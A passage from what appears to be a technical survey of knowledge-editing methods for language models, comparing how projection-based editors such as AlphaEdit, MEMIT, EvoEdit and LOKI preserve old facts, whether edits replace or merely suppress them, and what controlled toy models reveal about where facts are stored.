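MEMIT outlasted AlphaEdit in two of the three models once it also protected earlier edits. Some of AlphaEdit's original advantage over MEMIT may therefore have come from protecting earlier edits rather than from the projection.

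BetaEdit kept all three models working, and Llama-3's MMLU score was still 57.4 after 10,000 edits, but it did not preserve the old facts. Before editing, specificity was 21.8% in Llama-3 and 14.0% in Qwen3. Relative to those scores, Llama-3 lost about half of what this strict test can detect, and Qwen3 lost almost three-quarters.

The ablations give mixed evidence about the projector. In Llama-3 and Qwen3, efficacy on CounterFact was zero by 5,000 edits when Liu and colleagues either removed the leakage penalty or kept it but never updated the projector. In GPT-J, either change made little difference. Llama-3's failure with the leakage penalty and a fixed projector is odd, because MEMIT reached 87.1% with no projector. A fixed projector may be worse than none, but the two editors may also have weighted the old keys differently.

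### What the projector contributes

In *FisherEdit* (October 2026), Yang and colleagues question whether AlphaEdit's projector has much effect. They found that in Llama-3-8B-Instruct it was almost the identity matrix. Only a few dozen of the 14,336 directions in the layer's key space had eigenvalues above the threshold, so the projector left nearly every edit unchanged.

If P is exactly the identity, AlphaEdit's first edit with key k and residual r becomes

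Δ = rkᵀ / (1 + ‖k‖²)

This update is Kohonen's outer product with a scaling factor. It uses no information about existing keys, so an editor that uses it should do noticeably worse if the projection is what protects old facts.

Yang and colleagues tested this with about 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. Switching the projector off barely changed efficacy, generalisation or specificity at most regularisation strengths (the weight on ‖ΔP‖²). Changing the strength had a much larger effect. At 0.00001, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude and the edits failed, whereas at 10 the edits worked well.

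However, the exact strength matters little once the update is small enough to stay stable. For strengths between 0.001 and 1, the average of AlphaEdit's three scores varied by at most 0.5 points in Qwen2.5, excluding the weakest setting. In Llama-3, it stayed within 0.81 points of its value at the published setting.

Yang and colleagues also lowered the threshold so that the projector removed more directions. Specificity improved, but efficacy and generalisation dropped sharply. They conclude that the removed directions carry both old knowledge and information needed for the edit. Part of the gain in specificity may come from failed edits, which are less likely to disturb neighbouring facts.

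Their own figures suggest that the default projector does improve specificity slightly. In a separate ablation, they set all the weights in FisherEdit's penalty to one, which makes its objective the same as AlphaEdit's without the projector. Specificity was then 72.2%, compared with 75.0% for AlphaEdit at the same regularisation strength. This 2.8-point difference is larger than the variation of about 0.3 points that they found between repeated AlphaEdit runs.

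FisherEdit penalises changes to each weight according to how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight, without using existing keys. It estimates this sensitivity from squared gradients on 1,000 MMLU questions. Over three runs on Llama-3, it beat AlphaEdit by 2.5 points on paraphrases, but their specificity was almost the same, at 73.9% and 73.8%.

### Whether the two diagnoses agree

The two diagnoses fit together. Let τ be the threshold. Every direction that the projector keeps has an eigenvalue below τ, so

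‖ΔPK₀‖² ≤ τ‖ΔP‖²

The projector's limit on leakage grows in proportion to the size of the update, so something else has to keep the update small. AlphaEdit uses regularisation for this. A projector that is almost the identity keeps thousands of directions that existing keys use weakly, and the leakage BetaEdit measured occurs through these directions.

The papers differ on whether a better projection is worth having. Yang and colleagues abandon projection, while Liu and colleagues find a regularly updated projector essential in two of their three models. These results are compatible because Yang and colleagues made only about ten rounds of edits, while Liu and colleagues made up to 10,000. A projector could be nearly irrelevant over ten rounds but still matter over thousands, as small leaks accumulate. Yang and colleagues also tested the removal of the projector only on the three editing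 scores, so their results don't show how much it protects general abilities.

### How later methods respond

*EvoEdit* keeps the projection and blames AlphaEdit's failures on its fixed projector. After each batch, it removes the directions used by the new keys from the space available for later edits:

Pₜ = Pₜ₋₁ − QₜQₜᵀ

where the columns of Qₜ span the main directions of the new keys that were still available. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, *EvoEdit* reports an efficacy of 98.3% and 91.2% success on paraphrases, far above AlphaEdit's 66.8% and 58.3%. When edits arrived singly, success on the first 100 edited facts fell by 2% over 2,000 edits, compared with 53% for AlphaEdit.

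These results are strong for edited facts but weaker for old facts, where specificity was 63.9%, compared with about 89% in the unedited model. The method also can't continue indefinitely without approximation. If every new key removed one full direction, 14,336 independent keys would leave no directions free for edits in a layer of Llama-3-8B. *EvoEdit* proves that the updated projector protects all old and new keys exactly if the editor discards no small components. But when the old keys already span every direction, that exact projector is zero from the start.

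Eskandar and colleagues' method, LOKI, avoids the empty null space by projecting edits onto the null space of W itself, the input directions that W maps to zero. This space is never empty because a down-projection has more inputs than outputs. In Llama-3-8B, it has at least 10,240 dimensions.

They justify this with a theorem that any direction unused by all the keys seen in training must also lie in the null space of W. The converse need not hold, so the theorem doesn't provide the protection claimed for AlphaEdit. Existing keys can have components in the null space of W, and these have no effect on the output until the edit changes how W maps them.

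In an ablation with 1,000 single zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding LOKI's projection nevertheless raised specificity from 49% to 88% and efficacy from 83% to 91%. This is a much larger effect than Yang and colleagues found for AlphaEdit's projector, perhaps because LOKI removes 4,096 directions instead of a few dozen. LOKI also uses gradient descent and chooses different layers for each fact, so the results are not directly comparable. A control that removed 4,096 random directions would show whether the choice of directions matters or any large restriction would help.

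*CrispEdit* (2026) uses directions in weight space instead of key directions. It restricts edits to weight changes that barely affect a loss measuring the model's general capabilities, and finds these changes using an efficient approximation to the loss's curvature. This moves away from the memory theory because it protects the model's measured behaviour without assuming that W stores key-value pairs.

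Sugawara and Okada combined AlphaEdit updates from several parties with a merging rule designed for MEMIT. The rule inadvertently pushed up to 14% of the merged update, by norm, outside the permitted space. Specificity fell from 64.4% to 60.2%, then recovered under a rule that kept the update inside the space. Removing a few directions, as AlphaEdit does, may therefore help preserve specificity when an edit would otherwise use them. But the faulty merge also lowered efficacy by 17 points, so it distorted the edits in other ways.

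### Protected keys and protected facts

Because the sampled keys span every direction, a layer has no unused directions in which to write new facts. Edits can still succeed in directions that existing keys use only weakly, because small errors there don't change the model's old answers. This fits the view that the memory is overcrowded, but it doesn't confirm that the memory holds facts, because the covariance of any sufficiently varied set of keys would have full rank, whatever W does with them.

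The exact test of the linear-memory account therefore still hasn't been done. AlphaEdit's projection was never exact, so its losses can't refute the account. Its successes can't confirm the account either, because an editor with almost no projection did nearly as well.

Even an exact projection would protect only the outputs for the sampled keys and their combinations, so the model could still lose old facts. A model can reach one fact through several keys. Verma and colleagues found that the keys for a subject's English and Hindi names barely overlap, so preserving the output for one may not preserve it for the other. An old answer can also change because the model attends to an edited subject in the prompt, even if the output for the old fact's own key stays the same. A fact can also survive a small leak. Total leakage over K₀ therefore can't show which facts a model has lost.

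## Whether an edit replaces the old fact or only suppresses it

An edit should remove the fact it changes and preserve all others. Suppose W stores Marie Curie's discovery of radium as a key-value pair, and an edit changes radium to krypton. If the edit replaces the value, that layer no longer outputs radium, and every later computation that reads Curie's discovery from it should use krypton. If the edit only adds a stronger signal for krypton while the model can still retrieve radium from somewhere, radium should return when that signal weakens. Standard benchmarks cannot distinguish these cases because they count an edit as successful whenever krypton scores higher than radium.

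### One mask for thousands of edits

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tried to recover old answers by setting some of the edited matrix's weights to zero. They trained a binary mask, a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as W, to select which weights to keep (1) and which to set to zero (0).

For rank-one editing, the researchers made 3,000 separate CounterFact edits across ten relations and trained a single mask on all of them. The training objective rewarded masks that made the original object more probable than the new one. It penalised masks that removed more than 10% of the weights or moved the model's predictions away from those of the unedited model. They then tested the mask on 1,700 edits held out from training. For MEMIT, the multi-layer editor, they wrote 1,000 facts in one batch, trained a mask on only the last edited layer, and tested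 it on a batch of 1,000 other facts.

Before masking, the edited models preferred the original object for at most 1.7% of the rank-one edits and 7.2% of the MEMIT edits. The table shows the results on unseen edits after masking, as percentages.

| Editor | Model | Weights removed from the layer | Original object preferred | Original top prediction restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-one edit | GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 | 77 |
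| Rank-one edit | Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0 | 79 | 72 |
| Rank-one edit | Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 68 | 66 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 | 78 |
| MEMIT | Llama-3.2-3B | 8.8 | 78 | 65 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 | 70 | 60 |

In Meng and colleagues' tests, the unedited GPT-2 XL preferred the true object on about 78% of CounterFact's edit prompts, so 82% recovery is about the most anyone could expect. On ten relations absent from training, the rank-one masks also reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama-3.2.

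The mask was trained on other facts, so it can't have supplied the old answers, such as who discovered radium. Information about them must have survived the edits somewhere in the model. The mask also didn't succeed by damaging the model, since GPT-2 XL's perplexity rose from 17.8 to an average of 44.5 after a rank-one edit and masking lowered it to 25.7.

### The over-attention account

Holmov and colleagues argue that an edit makes the layer write an amplified signal at the subject, and that later attention layers respond to it so strongly that the model cannot produce the original fact. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer added 35 times as much to the new object's score as it had added to the original object's score before editing (4.55 versus 0.13). The contributions of later attention layers then rose sharply. The mask removed most of this rise but left the contributions of later MLP layers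 largely unchanged.

The final probabilities in GPT-2 XL fit this description. The unedited model gave the original object an average probability of 0.045, while the edited model gave the new object 0.87. In Llama-3.2, the corresponding average rose eightfold, but only from 0.000025 to 0.0002. Both values look too low for a confident answer, so the measurement may not have captured that model's answers properly.

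Holmov and colleagues' evidence for excessive attention is indirect. They measured how much the attention layers' outputs added to an answer's score. That contribution would also rise if attention worked normally but the edit had put "krypton" into the subject's representation, as Meng and colleagues' account predicts. Wang and colleagues' measurements of attention drift give better support because they show heads attending more strongly to the edited subject.

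The amplification may also come from how editors search for the new value rather than from writing into W itself. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, found that the usual learning rate of 0.5 produces value vectors far longer than the model's normal ones. At 0.01, MEMIT's value vectors had normal lengths, and its edits overfitted less than those of a method designed to prevent overfitting.

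Holmov and colleagues then tested whether rank-one editing could work with the mask already in place. Editing success fell from 98% to 38%, and they conclude that edits need the mechanism the mask removes. That conclusion is too strong, because over a third of the edits still succeeded. Even the most heavily masked output dimension in GPT-2 XL kept about a quarter of its weights, so an editor that took the mask into account could adjust the remaining weights until the layer returned v∗ exactly. The standard formula doesn't do this. Testing a random mask that removes as many weights from each output dimension would show how much of the drop comes from the formula ignoring the mask.

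### Where the old answer survived

Three explanations are compatible with the recovery of old answers after an edit. The fact may never have been stored in the edited layer, it may have been stored in both that layer and others, or it may have been stored only in that layer and still be there, suppressed by the edit.

Suppose the model's preference for radium over krypton is a sum of contributions, where positive numbers favour radium. The table shows what each account predicts for two interventions on the edited model.

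| Account | Original weights of the layer | Other layers | Edit | Edited model | Edit removed | Whole layer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never in this layer | 0 | +4 | −6 | −2 | +4 | +4 |
| Stored redundantly | +4 | +4 | −10 | −2 | +8 | +4 |
| Drowned out | +4 | 0 | −6 | −2 | +4 | 0 |

Removing the edit brings radium back under all three accounts, so this test cannot distinguish them. Removing the layer's whole output, however, separates the drowned-out account from the other two.

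The mask falls between these interventions because it deletes original weights along with parts of the edit. It deletes little of the edit, since by Holmov and colleagues' measure the update to GPT-2 XL was about a tenth as large at the masked positions as it was overall (1.85 compared with 18.47). The mask must therefore work partly by changing what the original weights contribute.

Their comparisons with simpler ways of choosing which weights to change favour the view that other layers supplied the old answers. Setting the largest weights of the edited matrix to zero reversed far more edits than restoring their pre-edit values. If the old fact were still intact beneath the edit, restoring the weights should work at least as well as zeroing them. When they changed whole columns at a time, they had to change 90% to 100% of the weights to reverse 90% of the edits. If this holds for zeroing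 as well as restoring, as their description suggests, models can prefer the old answer with almost nothing left in the edited matrix.

Neither comparison shows whether the edited layer held a redundant copy of the association before the edit. To find out, researchers would have to remove the association from that layer before editing it and, separately, from the other layers. Until then, the mask experiment supports the claim that the old answer survives in the model, but not Holmov and colleagues' stronger suggestion that edits suppress a fact stored in the matrix they change.

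However, a change to a single matrix can suppress old facts without erasing them. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports a fine-tuning experiment in which much of the forgetting came from the part of the weight change that acts on a direction shared by all keys. When recall of the old facts was at its lowest, 17%, removing that part from the weights raised it to 100%. After about 1,000 training steps, removing it raised recall from 55% to only 91%, so by then training had eroded some facts rather than only suppressing them.

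### When the old answer returns

Changing the context can also bring back the old answer, with no change to the weights. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, put one of three kinds of text before the edit prompt: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question containing the old fact, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" The table shows the percentage of cases in which edited versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct then gave the old answer.

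| Editor | Summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-one edit | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| Rank-one edit, corrected code | 55.0 | 64.4 | 40.5 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |

Xie and colleagues kept a prompt only if it had already made a model revert after editing with the rank-one method, MEMIT or MEND, so these figures do not estimate how often edits fail in ordinary use. They did not use AlphaEdit to select prompts, yet it had the highest reversion rates for summaries and repetitions. Larger models did not revert less often. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, MEMIT's reversion rates were 74.2% for summaries and 79.5% for repetitions.

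The added text also names or describes the old answer, so the model may have copied it. When the researchers traced the reversions, they found that the added text weakened the new answer at the subject's last token, but the old answer did not overtake it there. Instead, attention heads in later layers brought the old answer to the end of the prompt. Zeroing the most prominent heads in a rank-one-edited Llama-3 lowered the old answer's probability from 57.2% to 35.6%, while the new answer's rose only from 16.5% to 20.7%. Heads that copied "Joe Biden" from the preceding question would produce a similar pattern to heads that retrieved the name from stored knowledge. Repeating an unrelated name in the prompt would show how much copying contributes.

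Even a perfect linear memory would sometimes revert in a new context. Suppose that the context changes the subject's key from k∗ to k, and that the original matrix returned the same old value v_old for both. After the edit, the output is

Ŵk = v_old + p(v∗ − v_old) = (1 − p)v_old + pv∗

where p is the whitened overlap. With p = 0.4, the layer returns 60% of the old value and 40% of the new one. Unrelated text before a subject can lower the overlap that far, as Yan and colleagues found, so this could explain some reversions. The edit would then have replaced the value at one key without replacing it at all the keys the model uses for that subject.

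Signs that the old and new facts coexist also appear without hostile prompts. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) describes a Llama-3.1-8B model, edited with AlphaEdit, that generates the new fact and then text refuting it. The paper argues that the contradiction comes from overwriting an isolated fact, not from damage to the weights. It tests this by forcing an unedited model, whose old knowledge is intact, to begin its answer with the new object.

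Old and new facts can also coexist after ordinary fine-tuning, not just after closed-form edits. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models updated this way could generate the new answer while accepting both the old and new answers as correct.

### Negations and true-or-false questions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested whether edited models learn the new fact. One CounterFact edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. If the model has learned this as a fact, it should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". They also ran the reverse test, making the edit with the negated sentence and testing it with the ordinary one, and asked edited models whether the new statement was true or false.

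The study tested nine editors on four datasets, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The table gives MEMIT's results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as percentages. The first three columns of results show how often the model produced the new object exactly, and the last shows how often it judged the new statement true.

| Dataset | Ordinary edit and prompt | Ordinary edit, negated prompt | Negated edit, ordinary prompt | Judged true |
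|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 | 64.6 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 | 64.4 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 | 60.9 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 | 32.8 |

The other eight editors showed the same broad pattern. Wiki-CounterFact is an exception to Liu and colleagues' conclusion that all nine editors collapse on every dataset. On that dataset, the editors produced the new object on only 4% to 8% of negated prompts in Llama-3.

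The failures on negated prompts are unsurprising, because "is not" comes after the subject and only later layers can take it into account. The results for negated edits suggest that the value often just makes the model more likely to output "English", rather than encoding which language Darrieux spoke.

Some of these errors may come from the models themselves rather than the edits. A fair comparison would measure how often an unedited model completes the negated sentence with its own original answer, "French", but the published tables don't include this test. Producing "English" after "is not" also doesn't show whether the model still stores "French", so negation tests are better evidence of the new value's quality than of whether the old one remains.

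The true-or-false test provides more direct evidence about the old fact. For this score, Liu and colleagues excluded statements that the model labeled true both before and after editing. After MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model produced the new object for 93.4% of the CounterFact edits but labeled only 37.3% of the new statements true. On Wiki-CounterFact and MQuAKE, it labeled fewer than 15% true. A general tendency to answer "false" could partly explain these low rates. But if the model completes a sentence with "English" and then labels the completed sentence false, the edit has not established the new fact for both tasks.

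### Consequences of an edit

Replacing a fact should also change whatever the model derives from it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran et al., 2023) tests this with RippleEdits, a benchmark of 5,000 edits. In one example, an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then name Prince as Carminowe's sibling, give Carminowe's profession when asked about the professions of Prince's siblings, and include Carminowe among the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records. The edit should also apply to the name "Prince Roger Nelson", but shouldn't remove Tyka Nelson as Prince's sister or change who his mother is.

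Cohen and colleagues tested three editors on five models. The editors changed individual facts effectively but did poorly on most of these tests, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Larger models handled the consequences of an edit better. Scores on the benchmark need careful interpretation because it counts only edits that pass an initial check. When Park and Jo ran 100 edits in several models, between 18 and 99 passed, depending on the condition, so the scores came from different sets of facts.

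*Moir* (2026) reports the same gap in Qwen3-8B. After 2,000 MEMIT edits made in one batch, efficacy was 91% but portability was only 29%. Portability measures whether the edits carry over to questions that depend on them.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, distinguishes two kinds of two-step question that depend on an edited fact. Suppose an edit makes a woman a citizen of Japan. To name the head of state of her country, the model must retrieve "Japan" and then use a fact about Japan that it learned before the edit. After fine-tuning on the new citizenship, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered about 30% of such questions correctly. When the edit changed the second step instead, so that the new object was the answer, they answered 81% to 89% correctly.

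The linear-memory account predicts that closed-form edits, unlike fine-tuning, will tend to fail when they change the fact used in the second step of a question. If an edit changes Japan's head of state, the model produces the relevant key at the word "Japan". A question about the head of state of the woman's country doesn't contain that word, so the edited early layers may not receive the key.

Shi also compared the models' internal states at the phrase "her country" with their states when reading the names of countries. In Qwen2.5-7B, at the layer where the model finishes reading this phrase, the state was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23% of cases before fine-tuning and only 38% afterwards. Replacing the state with the model's own representation of the new country raised accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%. The fine-tuned model could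 use the new country when it received it in the right form. For most questions, though, the second step still used the old country, even though the model could state the new one. This is good evidence that the old and new facts coexist, although it comes from fine-tuning many matrices rather than from a rank-one edit. Among the existing methods that Shi compared, only AlphaEdit moved the state towards the new country, and its success in combining the two facts depended on how far it moved the state.

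### What an edit should be expected to change

The standard behind much of this criticism may be too high for an editor that writes one association. People also learn facts without immediately working out what follows from them. Someone who hears that a colleague has moved to Lyon has learned that fact, even if they then suggest lunch in Paris and notice the mistake only after a moment's thought.

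Ye and colleagues formalize this reply. An edit specifies what the model should output for one prompt. Infinitely many models would give that output while differing on every other question, and the edit doesn't determine which of them the editor will produce. Sometimes facts about the world don't determine the consequences either. Slocum, Minder and colleagues point out in *Believe It or Not* (2025) that if gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of a year might change or some other mechanism might preserve it.

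Ye and colleagues also show that edited models can often work out the consequences of an edit when the format lets them reason. They asked multi-step questions in an ordinary chat format and had another model grade the answers from 0 to 100 for agreement with the edit. Models with rank-one edits scored 55.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, 64.6 for Mistral-7B and 65.8 for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 3.4 to 6.4 for the unedited models. In Qwen3.5-9B, 56.7% of the answers received full marks and 24.2% received none. Of the correct answers, 81.3% stated the intermediate fact and then used it.

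Writing out the intermediate fact removes the difficulty that Shi identified. Once the model has written "Japan", that word produces its own key, and the model can retrieve facts about Japan in the usual way. Failures to answer in one step are therefore weak evidence against replacement, especially since Shi's unedited models combined their own facts correctly only about half the time. By the same argument, an edit's failure to reverse a relation or update a sibling's entry is also weak evidence, because those facts have different subjects and thus different keys.

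The reply does not apply when a model returns to the old answer for the same subject and relation, or rejects the new statement as false. Correct answers in these cases require only the edited association. Alternative names for the subject are harder for an editor to handle because their keys differ, but someone who had learned the fact would apply it under those names too. Handling negation also requires no additional knowledge, although the edit isn't responsible for a weakness that the unedited model shares.

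Other ways of changing a model's weights can have wider effects. Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than most editing studies use. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Implanting the claims with AlphaEdit rarely changed how the model did related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and the model abandoned the claims when challenged. Fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents consistent with each claim often changed how the model did related tasks and kept it from abandoning the claim, unless the claim was blatantly false. The comparison is uneven because the documents could spell out implications, whereas AlphaEdit received only single-sentence claims. But the fine-tuned models also used the claims in estimates that depended on them only through several logical steps, which suggests that how a fact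 enters the weights affects whether the rest of the model can use it.

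## What edits do in models whose storage is known

It is hard to tell whether an edit replaces a fact in a pretrained model, because nobody knows where or in what form the model stored it. Several research groups have therefore trained small models on invented facts or computed weights that store a chosen set of facts. They know every fact these models should recall and everything that should follow from an edit. In some of the models, they also know which matrix holds the facts, so they can see what an editing method does to the stored facts.

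### Memories built by formula

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, build W as a sum of outer products of random vectors, as Kohonen did. The number of associations W can store is roughly proportional to its number of weights, as in the earlier capacity results, and they prove the same for a whole MLP. When they trained both kinds of memory by gradient descent, capacity grew with size at the predicted rate. Training can therefore produce a memory whose capacity scales like that of the constructed one, though its weights may have a different form.

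A one-layer transformer can provably recall all its facts if either its attention or its MLP has enough parameters, so the task itself doesn't require storing the facts in the MLP.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, prove that any MLP is exactly an associative memory of Kohonen's type once its keys are whitened. Take F example inputs with keys k₁ to k_F, and let C be the average of kᵢkᵢᵀ, assumed invertible. Then for any key k,

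(1/F) Σ (Wkᵢ)(kᵢᵀC⁻¹k) = WCC⁻¹k = Wk

The layer's output is a weighted sum of its outputs for the examples, and each weight is proportional to the numerator of the whitened overlap p. This identity holds for any matrix, as does Meng and colleagues' assumption about the trained W, so it doesn't show that training stored facts in the layer.

To store the same number of facts, their best constructed MLP needed 6 to 10 times as many parameters as one trained by gradient descent, so training finds a more efficient arrangement than the formula does. The difference may matter little to the rest of the network, because Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, found that attention learned to use the stored facts in a similar way whether the MLP holding them was constructed or trained.

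### Replacing the whole layer

Garcia and colleagues also used a fact-storing MLP to test editing methods. They trained an MLP to store who wrote each of 16,384 books, froze it, and trained a one-layer transformer around it on sentences about the books. To edit the model, they trained a new MLP on the complete revised list of books and authors and swapped it in, leaving everything else unchanged. They compared this with three other editing methods, adapted to the model and tuned for the task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

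| Facts changed | Method | Edit prompts | Paraphrases | Unedited facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Swapped MLP | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| 2% | AlphaEdit | 89.6 | 89.9 | 98.1 |
| 2% | MEMIT | 64.3 | 64.5 | 99.0 |
| 2% | Rank-one edits | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.9 |
| 10% | Swapped MLP | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 10% | AlphaEdit | 48.2 | 48.2 | 76.6 |
| 10% | MEMIT | 0.4 | 0.3 | 99.5 |
| 10% | Rank-one edits | 83.4 | 83.2 | 0.1 |

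Swapping the MLP changed exactly the intended answers, so the model must read these facts from the MLP. Yet 328 rank-one edits to that MLP erased almost all the other facts. Similar losses in a pretrained model are therefore not evidence against the edited layer being a memory.

Overcrowding could explain much of the damage. The keys have 512 entries, so the earlier 1/√N estimate gives a typical overlap of about 0.044. If the residuals are equally long and point in unrelated directions, 328 edits would shift an unedited value by about 0.8 of a residual, and 1,638 edits by about 1.8. With 32 facts per key entry, many right answers probably lead by too little to survive such shifts. The editors also did better on a constructed MLP with 1,024 entries per key. With 10% of the facts changed, the best editor's overall score (the harmonic mean of the three measures) was 84.7% on the constructed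 MLP and 55.0% on the trained one. This fits the prediction that wider layers tolerate more edits, although the two layers also differed in how their weights were made.

Unlike the editors, the swap used the full list of old facts and replaced all three of the MLP's matrices, so the keys could change too. It shows that a layer of this size can hold the revised facts, but not that changing the down-projection alone would be enough. Refitting only the down-projection to all 16,384 facts would show how much leaving the keys fixed limits the editors.

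To keep the facts in the MLP, Garcia and colleagues froze parts of the attention layer and removed the connections that carried information around the MLP. In a related recall task, transformers appeared to store 2 to 8 times as many facts with the same MLP size when no test ruled out memorisation by attention. The researchers suspect that attention was storing some of those facts, as Nichani and colleagues' proof allows.

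### Entities arranged in circles

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, chose the facts a model would learn but not how it would store them. The invented facts cover 2,048 entities, arranged in three circles with different random orders. Each circle has eight relations, one for each neighbour up to four places away in either direction. A two-layer transformer learned from random walks such as "entity, relation, entity, relation, entity". It recalled 94% to 99% of the facts, depending on the circle, and correctly answered most questions that combined two relations in ways it had not seen. Plots of its internal states for the entities showed rings that matched the circles.

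Before editing, they checked whether the first MLP layer looked like a key-value store. Causal tracing favoured that layer over the second. In a two-dimensional plot, prompts from one circle with the same answer had similar keys and similar values, while an unrelated fact had different ones. The plot is weak evidence, because any layer that maps similar inputs to similar outputs would produce the same pattern.

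To measure distortion, they recorded the distance between the internal states for every pair of entities, giving a table of distances D₀ before an edit and D after it. The distortion is

R = ‖D − D₀‖ / ‖D₀‖

which is zero if no distance changes. They then made rank-one edits that replaced a correct neighbour with an entity one to four places further along. The table shows the average fall in accuracy on facts in each circle, in percentage points, and the distortion relative to that of a one-place edit.

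| Places moved | Edited circle | Circle the editor tried to preserve | Third circle | Relative distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 67.0 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 12.2 |
| 3 | 77.1 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 14.6 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 75.4 | 77.9 | 15.5 |

Inserting a single false fact could thus ruin most of what the model had learned. Even edits that corrected the model's mistakes lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average, and across these edits the distortion accounted for 90.5% of the variance in lost accuracy. MEMIT, AlphaEdit and another editor, PMET, reduced accuracy less when correcting mistakes, but still lowered it by 46 to 70 points when they moved an answer four places.

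Nishi and colleagues conclude that edits harm a model by "shattering" the geometry that its knowledge depends on. They treat the effect of edit distance as evidence of a causal link, but not proof. The interference formula suggests a simpler explanation. A more distant answer probably needs a longer residual, which shifts the output more for every overlapping key. The distorted rings would then be an effect of interference. The nearly equal losses in all three circles fit this explanation, since damage to one ring's geometry should hurt that ring most. Varying the edit distance while holding the residual's length fixed could distinguish the two explanations.

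Distance mattered much less in a similar comparison on GPT-2 XL, a pretrained model, which used rank-one edits to move 25 European cities to other countries. Moving a city to the country furthest from it in the model's internal geometry caused only 15% more distortion, on average, than moving it to the nearest. Another experiment used MEMIT to write 36 false statements about the order of the months into Llama-3-8B-Instruct. As the false answers moved from one to three months off, the model's ring-shaped representation of the months became more distorted and its scores on a reasoning exam gradually fell. *ManiEdit* (2026) builds on these findings with an editing method that aims to move only the outputs associated with the edited knowledge.

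### A memory that the model consults repeatedly

*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, the study of an explicit, addressable memory mentioned earlier, examines when editing a fact also changes the answers that depend on that fact. It trains models from scratch on about 40,000 invented facts and on questions that combine two of them. The dense model is an ordinary 12-layer transformer, and the looped model applies the same three layers four times. Two other models add a shared memory to these designs and read from it three times while processing a question. The memory consists of 128 small MLPs, and a router activates two at a time.

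In the looped model with memory, the paper establishes where most facts are stored. Switching off the memory reduced recall from 99.8% to 33%. Suppressing the small MLP the model mainly used for a fact reduced recall to 17% on average, while suppressing a different one had no effect. The model also used the same small MLP for a fact when that fact was the second step of a longer question.

Each edit changed the first fact in a two-step question. For example, a model may have learned that Ann's teacher is Bob and that Bob lives in Oslo. If an edit makes Carl her teacher, the correct answer to "Where does Ann's teacher live?" becomes the place where Carl lives. The edit counts as propagating only if the model gives that answer. The table shows average percentages over five training runs, with the range across runs in the last column.

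| Model | Direct edits that succeeded | Two-step answers updated | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100 | 1.4 | 0.0–3.3 |
| Looped | 100 | 12.9 | 3.9–29.7 |
| Dense with memory | 92 | 81.0 | 71.3–95.5 |
| Looped with memory | 90 | 86.3 | 77.8–91.9 |

The propagation rate includes only edits that changed the direct answer. If the model still names Bob as Ann's teacher, its failure to update the city doesn't show whether later steps use the edited fact. For the same reason, the study uses only questions that the models answered correctly before the edit. Excluding failed direct edits could favour the memory models, because it leaves out the facts that were hardest to edit in them. But even if every failed direct edit counted as a failure to propagate, the worst run with a memory would score about 48%, well above the best run without one.

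In all four models, the edit changes the last matrix of an MLP, which could act as a linear memory. The edit propagates in only some of them, so having such a matrix is not enough for an edit to propagate. The paper attributes the difference to whether the model stores each fact in a separate place that later computation reads again.

The dense model is a poor test of this explanation. It never learned to combine facts in new ways, so it had probably memorised the answers to the two-step questions used in the test, in which case changing the first fact need not change them. The looped model did learn to combine facts, so its low score is more informative, but the search for the best place to edit it was less thorough. The edits also pushed the output directly towards the new answer's word, without Meng and colleagues' search for a value. Such a push may change the direct answer without giving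 later layers the new fact in a form they can use, which is the difficulty Shi found in pretrained models.

Most two-step answers updated after an edit even without a separate slot for each fact. With only 13 small MLPs in the memory, each holding about 3,000 facts, 78% of these answers updated, though edits changed about 5% of unrelated facts instead of 1.5%.

*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) makes the related argument that editing a fact cannot update its logical consequences unless the model's representations already have the structure to express them. It does not establish whether large pretrained models have that structure.

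### Which signs of a memory also appear in pretrained models

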